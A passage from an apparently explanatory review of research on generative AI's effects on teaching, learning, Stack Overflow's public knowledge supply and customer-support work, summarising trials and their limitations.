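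The comparison favours the chatbot in several ways. Raters saw only one reply to each question. The researchers picked each web text at random from the top five, whereas a person searching would choose the most promising link or check several. Some raters marked a page as inaccurate because it answered a different question, such as a page about "affect" for a teacher who had asked about "effect", so the 31% partly measures irrelevance. It also rests on only about 70 ratings, because the researchers reworded the rating question after the first four raters and dropped their replies to it. Errors may also be harder to spot in a short, fluent answer than in a rambling page.

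The raters came from around the world, and few if any had probably taught in Sierra Leone. They could judge whether a fact was right, but not whether a lesson would work with 42 children and no electricity. Their ratings are good evidence that the chatbot answered basic school questions better than a random search result, but weaker evidence that it did better than a thorough search. The ratings show little about how well the answers suited local classrooms.

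Two of the paper's authors disclosed that they held shares in Fab Inc. The Columbia University team did the analysis and stated that it had full intellectual freedom.

The calculation leaves out the difficulty some teachers had in early trials with writing questions the chatbot could usefully answer, though training helped. The few teachers with a bachelor's degree used it 130% more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, cheap answers most benefit people who already know what to ask, a pattern that also appears in the Kenyan trial of an AI adviser for business owners.

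### From teachers to pupils

Björkegren and colleagues did not measure what the teachers did with the answers or what their pupils learned. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth studied these questions in a chain of private schools in Turkey, with discouraging results, in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (June 2026). For ten weeks in spring 2025, they gave a random group of teachers a ChatGPT-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum. The teachers used it mostly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams.

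Pupils whose teachers had the assistant were 0.11 standard deviations less motivated. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, so researchers can use it to compare results from different tests. A gain of a quarter of a standard deviation moves a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 60% of her classmates. Average achievement did not change overall, but it fell among pupils of the weaker teachers. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports that the trial covered 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils, and that the comparison teachers could use other AI tools. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers revised the AI's drafts while weaker ones used them unchanged, but the researchers did not observe any lessons.

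There is some reason to expect better results in Sierra Leone. The Turkish teachers mainly had the AI produce material they would otherwise have written themselves, whereas the teachers in Sierra Leone mainly asked about things they wanted to know, and still had to do the teaching themselves. This is a guess that a trial in Sierra Leone would have to test.

The closest study to such a trial gave the chatbot to pupils rather than teachers. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes an experiment in 48 mathematics classes at 12 government-supported secondary schools in Sierra Leone's Port Loko District. Google and its partner Fab AI chose half the classes at random to use Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that mostly responds with questions and hints. These classes used it in half their lessons for eight weeks between October and December 2025. Pupils worked in pairs on a tablet or computer,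 and the teacher introduced each lesson and led a discussion afterwards. Schools started at different times, so the experiment spanned nine weeks, with Gemini 2.5 Pro used for the first six and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three.

Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a mathematics test than those in the other classes, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The uncertainty range runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be trivial or very large. Google equates the gain, made over eight weeks, with 1.2 to 1.7 years of normal progress. That figure is large because pupils in many poor countries learn so little mathematics in a school year that a moderate gain equals more than a year's progress.

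Stronger pupils gained most. The benefit rose by 0.195 for each additional standard deviation in a pupil's starting score. If the relationship is linear, a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and a pupil one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. Google acknowledges that this would widen the gap between pupils, and suspects that weak reading, unfamiliarity with computers and low motivation held back those who started behind.

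The trial tested Gemini as part of a package that also included devices, work in pairs and a fixed lesson structure, while the other classes carried on as usual. All the teachers received the same training, so training does not explain the gain, but it is unclear how much the devices and the pair work contributed. No class used the same devices for web search, so the result does not show that AI teaches better than the web.

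Missing test scores are also a concern. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the American Economic Association's public record of randomised trials, lists 1,763 enrolled pupils, of whom 1,423 had scores from both the start and the end. If weaker pupils went missing more often from one group than from the other, the result could be too high or too low.

About 69% of the pupils reached the target of 12 hours with Gemini. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Google DeepMind's own account, Ghahramani (2026) contrasts this with the 5% typical of voluntary tools. But teachers had set aside lesson time for Gemini, so the 69% mostly reflects attendance rather than voluntary use.

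### What students do with a tutor

A study in Tennessee also shows the value of scheduled time, though time alone was not enough. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools for two school years, from 2024 to 2026. They randomly chose grades in which struggling pupils would spend their daily remedial mathematics sessions on Khan Academy, a free library of exercises and videos, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gave hints but withheld answers. Pupils in the other grades continued with ordinary teaching and other practice software.

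The pupils with Khanmigo gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what one would expect from Khan Academy without any AI, based on earlier studies. Although 96% of them tried the tutor at least once, they seldom used it. The median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the sessions in which she had made a mistake. Most messages were one or two words or a click on a suggested prompt, and about 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The program cost roughly $15 per pupil per year, so even a small gain is good value, but the gain probably came from the extra practice.

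*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reported in October 2026 that University of Maryland students with an AI tutor got lower grades. The study covered 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. In the autumn of 2025, a randomly chosen half of the instructors added an assistant that ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and drew its answers from their course materials. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor in comparisons between sections of the same course. Across all the courses they were 0.29 lower, a difference that chance could more easily explain. Students' recorded participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

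About 74% of the students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% for practice or help preparing for tests, and under 1% for comments on their own work. Students who used the tutor reported asking their instructors fewer questions than classmates who didn't use it. The tutor seems to have replaced studying that would have taught them more, although the researchers could not observe this directly. Grades fell more than twice as much for students whose parents had not gone to university as for other students. The size of the loss is uncertain because final grades are a less uniform measure than a common exam, and 30 instructors are few for an effect this large.

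A larger trial, which appeared in November 2026, found a gain of almost the same size. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) studied 7,200 students between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, mostly in applied mathematics, statistics and business analysis courses. Instructors designed their own AI tools with technical help, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to start using them at once or a term later. Scores in supervised exams without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers weighted classes equally and by 0.32 when they weighted students equally.

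Li and colleagues credit the instructors' control over the tools. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Maryland instructors also chose the materials and could switch their assistant between explaining and tutoring. How students used the tools may matter more. Most instructors in the larger trial required students to attempt a problem before getting an answer, and students most often said they valued practice and exam preparation. The larger trial also used better tests, but it does not settle the matter, because the lower end of its range is close to zero and it had too few classes to show which designs worked.

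Short experiments usually show better results than these. In *StudentBench* (2026), researchers randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor before they answered questions from the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools, and found equal gains from the AI and human tutors. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated review of studies in mathematics, puts the typical gain at 0.52 standard deviations across 37 studies, though results varied widely. Many trials in this field last a single session, in which students have little to do but work with the tutor, whereas over a term they can ignore it or let it do their work.

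These trials are worrying on who gains, one of the four measures from the African evidence. Gemini helped the stronger pupils most, the assistant in Turkey did harm where teachers were weaker, and the Maryland tutor did most harm to students from families without university experience. An exception may be Goblins, a mathematics practice website with an AI tutor that Liu also studied. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that it seemed to engage pupils who were still learning English and pupils with disabilities. Pupils who used it more scored higher, but they were not randomly assigned, and keener pupils may have practised more.

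### Use by country and by language

The countries with the most to gain from cheap answers still use chatbots least. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* estimates that 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North, broadly the richer countries, used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, against 15.4% in the Global South. For the second half of 2025, Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) gave 24.7% and 14.1%. The gap grew from 10.6 to 12.1 percentage points, but the ratio hardly changed, from 1.75 to 1.79, because use grew at almost the same proportional rate in both groups. Use also varies widely within each group. Digital Watch's *Worldwide AI adoption surges, new report shows* gives 70.1% for the United Arab Emirates and 17.8% for the world.

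Microsoft bases these estimates on data from its own products and adjusts them for each country's devices, internet access and population. They are probably least reliable in Africa, where few people own a computer. They may also miss people who use generative AI only through WhatsApp, such as a teacher who used only theTeacher.AI.

Web traffic gives a more hopeful picture. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yan Liu and He Wang, which found that low-income and lower-middle-income countries produced about 15% of the world's traffic to search engines but about 25% of its traffic to chatbots. Fewer people in poor countries are online, but those who are seem to use chatbots more, relative to search, than people in rich countries do. Price may be one reason. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that people in Africa used DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot, two to four times as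 much as people elsewhere in the second half of 2025.

Language may be a harder barrier than price. The chatbot worked only in English, Sierra Leone's official language, and 95% of the surveyed teachers said English was a main language at home. Many of their pupils' parents are more at ease in Krio, Mende or Temne. Björkegren and colleagues warn that language models work best in English and are less useful in languages with little text to train on.

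Recent evidence on this point is mostly indirect. Microsoft attributes part of the fast growth in AI use in Asia in early 2026 to models that handle Asian languages better, and the largest increases were in South Korea, Thailand and Japan. This suggests that people take up the tools once they work well in their own language. But Korean, Thai and Japanese all have large bodies of digital text, and the growth figures measure use, not the accuracy of the answers. Little can be inferred from them about how well a current model would answer a parent who asked in Temne about her child's homework.

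## Stack Overflow and the supply of public knowledge

When a teacher in Sierra Leone asks a chatbot about fractions, nobody else sees the answer. The internet widened access to knowledge partly because so many answers were public. One person explained something once, and thousands could read it later. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers post questions and volunteers answer them, was one of the most successful examples. It opened in 2008 and holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, all free to read. Chatbots learned to program partly from this archive, and programmers now ask them many of the questions they once posted there.

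PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, tabulated the number of new questions from the site's public database.

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (peak year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

*Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives 109,120 questions for November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. Users posted about as many in all of 2025, and 969 in September 2026. Recent monthly figures are uncertain. PPC Land's August table gives 1,076 questions for June 2026, while Cornelißen's October table gives 1,705. The database omits deleted questions, but deletions can only lower a count, so they cannot explain the rise. No plausible revision would change the overall picture of steep decline.

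ChatGPT cannot explain all of the decline, because the yearly total was already 39% below its peak by 2022. Users had long complained of hostile moderation. PPC Land mentions a sample of 968 posts by newcomers, of which 49% were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation.

### How much of the fall came from ChatGPT

To separate ChatGPT's effect from the older decline, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that they expected ChatGPT to affect less. Two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, since OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two were forums for university-level and research mathematics. The free version of ChatGPT was poor at mathematics in early 2023, scoring in the bottom fifth on an advanced high-school exam.

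They counted weekly posts, meaning questions and answers together, from January 2022 to May 2023, and used the same difference-in-differences method as the African cable studies:

log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × (Stack Overflow, after ChatGPT) + error

β, the estimated effect of ChatGPT, came out at −0.163, which corresponds to a fall of 15%, because e^−0.163 is about 0.85. That figure is the average over the first six months. The gap widened as more people took up ChatGPT, and settled at about 25% by the end of April 2023. In raw numbers, weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in half a year, when the earlier trend was a loss of some 7,000 a year. For questions alone the average fall was 10%, and chance could more easily explain it.

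The researchers regard 25% as a lower bound, since some users of the Russian, Chinese and mathematics sites used for comparison must have used ChatGPT too. They did not extend the comparison beyond May 2023 because, by then, rival models were spreading in Russia and China and models were getting better at mathematics, so AI was affecting the comparison sites as well. There is no such control group for the much larger losses since then, so nobody can say exactly how much of the 99% fall from the peak is due to AI.

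Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, reached a similar result with a different method. They combined the traffic of other large websites into a series that closely tracked visits to Stack Overflow before ChatGPT, then used it to predict what visits would have been without ChatGPT. By March 2023 the site was getting about a million (12%) fewer visits a day than predicted. Questions also fell, most sharply on topics such as Python, where training data included many public examples, and least on topics such as Amazon's cloud services, where a good answer depends on a company's own set-up.

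Burtch and colleagues found no such fall in Reddit's programming communities, which covered many of the same topics. They attribute this to social ties, since people go to Reddit to talk as well as to get answers. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and their data end in March 2023. What people post can also change while the number of posts stays steady. If the explanation is right, the communities most at risk are those that only answered questions, which also had the most easily searched archives.

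### Whether the lost posts were worth having

The posts Stack Overflow lost in the first six months after ChatGPT's release were not mainly repeats, which it could have lost without harm. Duplicates make up only about 3% of posts. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found that the share of posts voted down hardly changed, whereas it should have shrunk if ChatGPT had replaced mainly bad posts. People who had posted before, whether twice or fifty times, cut their posts by about 22% relative to the comparison sites, those with more than a hundred posts by about 15%, and first-time users by only 8%. Burtch and colleagues disagree about new users, finding that newer accounts were the most likely to leave.

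Votes are a crude measure, however, and later work suggests that simple questions did decline first. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports on a paper by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, which found that posts on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's launch, or about 10,700 questions a month, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,700 a month.

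Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had an AI model grade 54,600 questions from 2020 to 2025 by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33% to 7% of the total, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. They conclude that AI erodes easy knowledge first and that harder knowledge persists.

But these are shares of a total that had collapsed. If the same shares held across the whole site, about 16,000 of the 109,120 questions asked in November 2022 were advanced. Three years later, when the site received at most about 4,200 questions a month, about 2,200 were. By this rough calculation, the site lost more than 85% of its hard questions as well. Some of the missing questions may have become easy for a model to answer, which would benefit the people asking. Chatbots may have answered others wrongly, and there is no public record of which were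 which.

### Why fewer public answers may matter

The most direct loss is to other readers. When a programmer works out a strange error with a chatbot, the next person to meet it starts from nothing. The loss is small if the chatbot can solve the error again, but larger if she had to correct the chatbot several times, because her corrections stay in a private conversation.

Model developers also lose new training material. Public archives cover only software that existed when people wrote them, so a model has few old questions to learn from about a tool released in 2026. When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues wrote, early experiments suggested that training models on other models' output made them worse, and the paper compared this to photocopying a photocopy. Companies that run popular chatbots can still learn from their users' conversations, but competitors and the public cannot, so a few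 firms would hold the kind of knowledge that anyone could once copy.

Stack Overflow's volunteers also lose rewards when readership falls. They earn reputation points and visibility, which some use to impress employers. When they earn less of both, good answerers have less reason to stay, and then fewer people have a reason to ask. There is some evidence of this spiral. In the 2023 data, experienced users cut their answers more than their questions. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports on a University of Auckland study that followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that users with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate.

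Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, add that people who had mainly asked questions began to post more answers after ChatGPT appeared. Their answers became more similar to GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. AI made answers easier to write but did not turn novices into experts. People who had mainly answered questions posted fewer answers, and askers accepted more of them. The study's data end in November 2023, so they cover only the early part of the decline.

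Other sites that depend on readers are losing them too. PPC Land reports that Wikipedia lost 8% of its human visitors over a year, while automated programs that collect its pages increased its total traffic. Kim and colleagues cite research in which views and edits fell further for Wikipedia articles that resembled ChatGPT's answers than for other articles. In a randomised experiment with 1,065 people, Google's AI summaries cut clicks to other websites by 39.8% and did not improve users' ratings of their searches. Wikipedia's loss is small compared with Stack Overflow's, and its editors do not depend on advertising, but a small commercial site that loses 40% of its visitors may close.

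### A model in which AI first harms and then helps

Krasowski (2026), in *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online*, treats the web as a market to ask whether the gains from chatbots could outweigh such losses. In this market, most potential authors would write a mediocre page and a few would write an excellent one. They publish only if the money or satisfaction they get from readers makes writing worthwhile. Readers favour better pages but also follow their own tastes.

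Then a chatbot arrives. It combines all the published pages into answers of its own, with a skill that Krasowski calls φ, and draws a share φ/(1 + φ) of the readers. AI also cuts authors' costs by a fraction η. The effect on supply is:

pages published = pages without AI ÷ [(1 − η) × (1 + φ)]

If φ is 1, half the readers use the chatbot, and half the pages disappear unless the cost of writing also falls by half. The supply of pages stays the same only if AI cuts the cost of writing by the same percentage as it reduces readership.

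What people read is a different matter, because it includes the chatbot's answers. With simple values for the remaining quantities (quality spread γ = 3, weight of taste θ = 1, the return from serving every reader three times the cost of a page, and no cost saving), Krasowski's formula for average quality relative to a world without AI becomes:

(1 + φ)^(−2/3) × [1 + 1.5 × φ² ÷ (1 + φ)]

The first factor shrinks as readers leave the web, and the second grows as the chatbot improves.

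| Chatbot's skill (φ) | Readers using it | Pages published (no AI = 100) | Quality of what people read (no AI = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 80 | 93 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67 | 95 |
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 110 |
| 2 | 67% | 33 | 144 |

The values are arbitrary, but Krasowski's general result is that quality falls and then rises as the chatbot improves. A weak chatbot lowers quality because some readers prefer it even though its answers are worse than the pages they would have found. Making writing easier does not help at this stage because it mostly adds poor pages. A skilled chatbot can give better answers than any single page because it draws on all of them. On this view, the decline in activity on Stack Overflow may be part of a temporary drop in quality that ends when models become good enough.

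The hopeful half of the result depends heavily on a condition Krasowski places on θ and γ, which no data yet support. In the last row, two-thirds of the pages have gone. Under that condition, if φ kept rising with no cost saving, pages would dwindle towards nothing while the chatbot's answers kept improving. The model also leaves out the passage of time, so a page from 2015 is worth as much as one from this year, and the archive cannot go stale. Krasowski lists other simplifications, including that chatbots never send readers on to their sources. The April 2026 draft is theory only, with a test on browsing records still to come.

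### Replies to the worry

Programming models improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, while new questions on Stack Overflow nearly stopped. This is the best evidence against the fear that models would run short of training material. Models still learn about new tools from manuals and published code. They can also learn by writing programs and running them against tests, with training reinforcing the attempts that pass. A computer can therefore provide some of the correction that once came from volunteers.

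The reply is strongest for programming, where a computer can check the answer. It would be much weaker for questions such as which sales-tax rule applies to home-made jam, or what lesson would suit a class of 42 children without electricity. Answers to such questions come from people who have tried something and written down what happened. Even in programming, tests show whether code works but are less help in deciding whether a library is worth adopting.

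Another reply is that AI companies can pay or credit their sources. OpenAI signed a partnership with Stack Overflow in 2024. According to PPC Land, Reddit earned $36 million from licensing its data in a recent quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising. Stack Overflow has less bargaining power because its users publish under a licence that lets anyone reuse their answers with credit. The payments also go to the company, and the volunteers who wrote the answers get nothing unless it shares them. Credit might suit the volunteers better. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) found that 93% of those who answered the question thought it at least somewhat important that AI answers cite their sources, though authors gain nothing from a citation if few people follow it.

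Stack Overflow denies that it is dying. In a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company argues that people now reach the same knowledge through other tools, and it has opened an exchange where AI agents can share and check solutions. In its survey, 64% of respondents visited less often for simple questions, and some came to check what an AI had told them. The company's argument is fair for the existing archive but less reassuring about new knowledge, since 969 questions a month cannot keep up with a field that changes as quickly as software.

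### Learning from a chatbot and learning from search

Public answers also required people to read, compare and choose, and a chatbot does much of that work for them. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. Households that took up ChatGPT spent less time on search and news sites and more on entertainment, while their total time on useful tasks, including ChatGPT, stayed the same. The economists infer from this that useful tasks became 76% to 176% more efficient. The records show how long people spent but not what they achieved, so a household that learned less in the same time would look the same.

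In *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (2025), Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun report seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants. They asked people to learn about an everyday topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, and randomly assigned them to use either a language model or ordinary web links. Participants then wrote advice for someone else. Those who had used the model felt they had learned less deeply, and they wrote shorter and less original advice, which readers were less inclined to follow. The difference remained when the researchers gave both groups the same facts, and when the model's summary came with links.

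Matthias Stadler, Maria Bannert and Michael Sailer found a similar trade-off in *Cognitive ease at a cost* (2024). They had 91 German university students use either ChatGPT or Google to research whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are safe. The ChatGPT group found the work less tiring but justified their recommendations less well. Both studies measured what people wrote soon afterwards, which is a reasonable sign of understanding but does not show what they remembered a month later. The participants also weren't trying to pass an exam or keep a job, and people with more at stake might have asked the chatbot harder questions.

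*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial in a Turkish high school. Nearly a thousand pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that gave hints instead of answers, or only their books and notes. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the hinting version by 127%. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than pupils who had used only books, and those who had used the hinting version scored about the same as the book group. The trial compared AI with books, not web search, and the pupils were teenagers who may have been willing to copy answers.

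Shallower learning may not matter for someone who needs an answer once, such as a shopkeeper with a tax form. It matters more for a trainee programmer, who will later have to judge whether a chatbot's code is safe to use. On Stack Overflow, such trainees could once compare several answers and read other users' arguments over which was best.

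## Customer support agents with an AI assistant

Stack Overflow's volunteers could share only what they could put into words. Much of what makes someone good at a job is tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and cannot fully explain. Explicit knowledge fits into rules and written procedures. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell". Autor (2026) uses this line in his lecture slides *LAIbor Economics* to explain how AI differs from earlier computing.

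Older software follows a programmer's instructions, so it cannot do a job that nobody can explain. A machine learning system infers patterns from examples instead. Given enough recordings of skilled people at work, it might pick up habits those people could not describe and suggest them to everybody else. If so, generative AI would spread a kind of knowledge that the internet mostly could not.

The leading test of this idea is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which followed 5,172 human customer support agents at a large American company that sells business software to small and medium-sized firms.

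### A tool that learned from the best agents

The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered customers' questions by online chat. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time finding out what was wrong. The best agents asked more questions before offering a solution, which kept them from solving the wrong problem. They were also good at calming people down. For example, if a customer could not log in because caps lock was on, a tactful agent would say that she always forgot to check that too.

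An AI company built the assistant on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and trained it further on the firm's chats, with labels for how long each took and whether the agent solved the problem. The company gave extra weight to chats by top performers. During a live chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to the firm's internal documents. Only agents saw these, and they could send, edit or ignore them. On average, agents followed 38% of the suggestions.

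The firm introduced the tool mainly between the autumn of 2020 and the winter of 2021. Two trainers ran every training session, and the budget covered a limited number of agents, so people in the same team got access at different times and 1,636 got it in all. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore use difference-in-differences, comparing agents who had just got the tool with agents who had not:

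problems solved per hour = agent effect + month effect + experience effect + β × (agent has the tool) + error

The agent effect controls for fixed differences between agents, as the place effect did for places in the African cable study, and the experience effect controls for the improvement that comes with time in the job. The effect of the tool, β, was an extra 0.30 problems solved an hour, or 15%.

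| Measure | Before the tool | Change with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes (8.5%) |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 (15%) |
| Share of problems solved | 82% | +1.3 points (could be chance) |
| Customer satisfaction score | 80 | −0.1 points (no real change) |

Agents worked faster and handled more chats at once, and on average the quality of their work held up.

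Managers decided who got the tool first, and they tended to pick stronger agents, who already solved 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 among agents who never got it. The agent effect should remove that difference. The researchers also repeated the estimate using the date an agent's team first got access instead of the agent's own date, and the estimated gain rose to 0.55 problems an hour. The firm had also run a randomised pilot with about 50 agents in August 2020. The gain there was similar, but the data lack records of the pilot's comparison group, so the researchers compared the pilot users with all the agents without the tool.

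### Who gained

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by a combined measure of speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction. Agents in the lowest fifth solved 36% more problems an hour with the tool, while those in the highest fifth solved no more than before. Similarly, agents in their first month solved 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year in the job did not improve. New agents with the tool solved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

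The best agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Both declines were statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the AI's suggestions distracted these agents, or that the agents sent an adequate suggested reply when they could have written a better one. Even so, these agents followed more of the suggestions as the months went by.

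Among agents with under six months in the job, the share leaving fell by about 10 percentage points, from 25%. This result is less certain than the others because a person leaves only once, so the same agent can't be compared before and after getting the tool, and because managers may have given the tool to people they expected to stay. The work may also have become more pleasant. Customers' messages became noticeably friendlier, and requests to speak to a manager, which came up in about 6% of chats, fell by nearly a quarter.

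### Whether know-how passed between agents

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether the tool passed on the best agents' habits, since it could have produced similar gains just by typing faster than a beginner. They scored how similar in meaning the agents' messages were, from 0 to 1. Without the tool, the similarity between the strongest and weakest agents' messages stayed at 0.55. With it, the similarity rose to 0.61, and the weaker agents' writing changed more. An agent's own messages from different months scored about 0.67, so the tool moved the score about halfway to that level.

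The convergence in agents' messages is suggestive evidence at best, as the researchers acknowledge, because messages also change when customers bring different problems. Part of the convergence may also reflect better English, since the tool made agents' writing more fluent, especially in the Philippines. An agent can write like a top performer without being as good at diagnosing faults.

Software failures gave a stronger test of whether agents were learning from the assistant. It occasionally went down for minutes or hours, and agents had to work alone. They still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they first got the tool. The gain was small if the failure came a month after they got access and larger after three months, as one would expect if they were learning. Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start showed the gain. Failures were rare, so the estimates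 are imprecise, and agents who took the advice may have been quicker learners anyway.

The Turkish pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did worse once they lost access to it. The support agents were better placed to learn from their assistant, because they saw how a real customer reacted to each suggested reply they sent. Their earlier training was a short weekly session in which a manager reviewed a few chats and often just told them to be quicker.

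### Compared with a searchable manual

Like most large firms, this one already kept its procedures on an intranet, an internal website that staff can search. But an intranet can hold only what somebody has written down, and a new agent must work out what a problem is called before she can look it up, while a frustrated customer waits. The assistant automatically suggested the agent's next sentence based on the conversation.

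But because the assistant also linked to the manual, some of the 15% gain must come from agents finding written documents faster. Differences between topics also suggest this. Chats about payroll and account access, which every agent knew well, became about 10% shorter, while chats on moderately rare topics became 14% shorter. Without the assistant, an agent facing an unfamiliar problem would have had to search for the answer. The study does not separate this benefit from the spread of tacit knowledge.

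An experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba comes closer to a direct comparison, because every agent could already search a library of standard replies and procedures by keyword. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company also gave a random half of 5,940 new agents an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. The assistant ran on Alibaba's Qwen models and suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

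Agents with the assistant identified problems 7.9% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale, and customers came back with the same problem within three days as often as before. The rules on what agents could offer had not changed, so diagnosing problems better did not let them offer better remedies. Agents used the suggestions in fewer than a third of their chats, which partly explains the small gains. But a model may also add little where staff already have good written procedures and follow strict rules.

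Ni and colleagues also found that the tool raised ratings by 0.81 in the lowest-rated fifth of agents and lowered them by 0.28 in the highest-rated fifth, whose members spent longer away in other chats when they used it. These estimates are probably too large. The researchers sorted agents by their ratings in the four weeks before the trial, and people sorted that way tend to drift back towards the average without any help. The lowest group's ratings rose by 0.80 in all, so an effect of 0.81 would mean that none of the rise came from this drift. The highest group used the tool in only 18% of chats, so it would have had to lower their ratings by about 1.5 points in those chats to reduce their overall rating by 0.28. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for the same drift in their own data and found that agents at every skill level improved after getting the tool.

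### How typical the firm is

Support work suits this kind of tool unusually well. Two subjects, payroll and account access, made up half of the firm's chats, and 16 subjects made up more than 90%. The product changed little. The firm had a written record of every conversation, knew which ones had ended well, and could measure the result within the hour. A nurse or a site manager leaves no such record, and it may take months to learn whether their decisions were right. Where products or rules change quickly, a model trained on old conversations could also spread outdated habits.

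The study leaves out jobs and wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the firm could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. Whether it would then employ fewer agents depends on whether customers ask for more help as support improves, which the data don't cover. A firm using a current model could also let it answer many customers directly, which would leave new agents fewer chats to learn from.

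### Who is paid for the know-how

The best agents supplied the most important examples, but their own output did not rise. Bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay and depended on the agent's own results, so a top performer whose chats taught hundreds of colleagues earned nothing extra for it. Managers interviewed for the study thought that some agents' bonuses had risen, but added that firms often raise the targets when too many people meet them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest paying people for what they contribute to the model. Without such pay, the best agents have less reason to work out new solutions, and later versions of the tool would have less to learn from. Stack Overflow's volunteers faced a similar loss of reward.

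In *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) use a hypothetical support agent to trace how a worker's judgement becomes the firm's property. The agent replaces the assistant's poor reply to a customer in financial hardship with one that grants an exception. The firm logs both replies, approves hers as a model answer, trains the assistant to prefer it, and builds the next assistant on the result. When she leaves, she keeps her skill but loses access to the assistant she helped train. Nobody can reliably remove, or even measure, her contribution to the trained model. The firm also has a claim, since it paid her wages and supplied the customers.

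Workers who understand that employers can train AI on records of their work may hold back what they know. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which a random half of the participants watched a video explaining this. In a later version with 971 people, described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, 41% of those who saw the explanation turned down a $10 bonus for sharing their survey answers, compared with 25% of the others. Refusing $10 in a survey is very different from hiding knowledge at work, but the participants did give up real money.

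Most participants wanted each worker to own and sell her own data. Cullen and colleagues' model of wage bargaining shows why this could disappoint them. Suppose two agents have the same skills, and recordings of either one would let the firm build an assistant worth $100,000. If each bargains alone, neither can ask for much, because the firm can buy from the other. If they bargain together, the firm can't build the assistant without them, so they can claim a share of the $100,000. Real workers know different things, so each would have more bargaining power than in this extreme case.

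### Workers with different education

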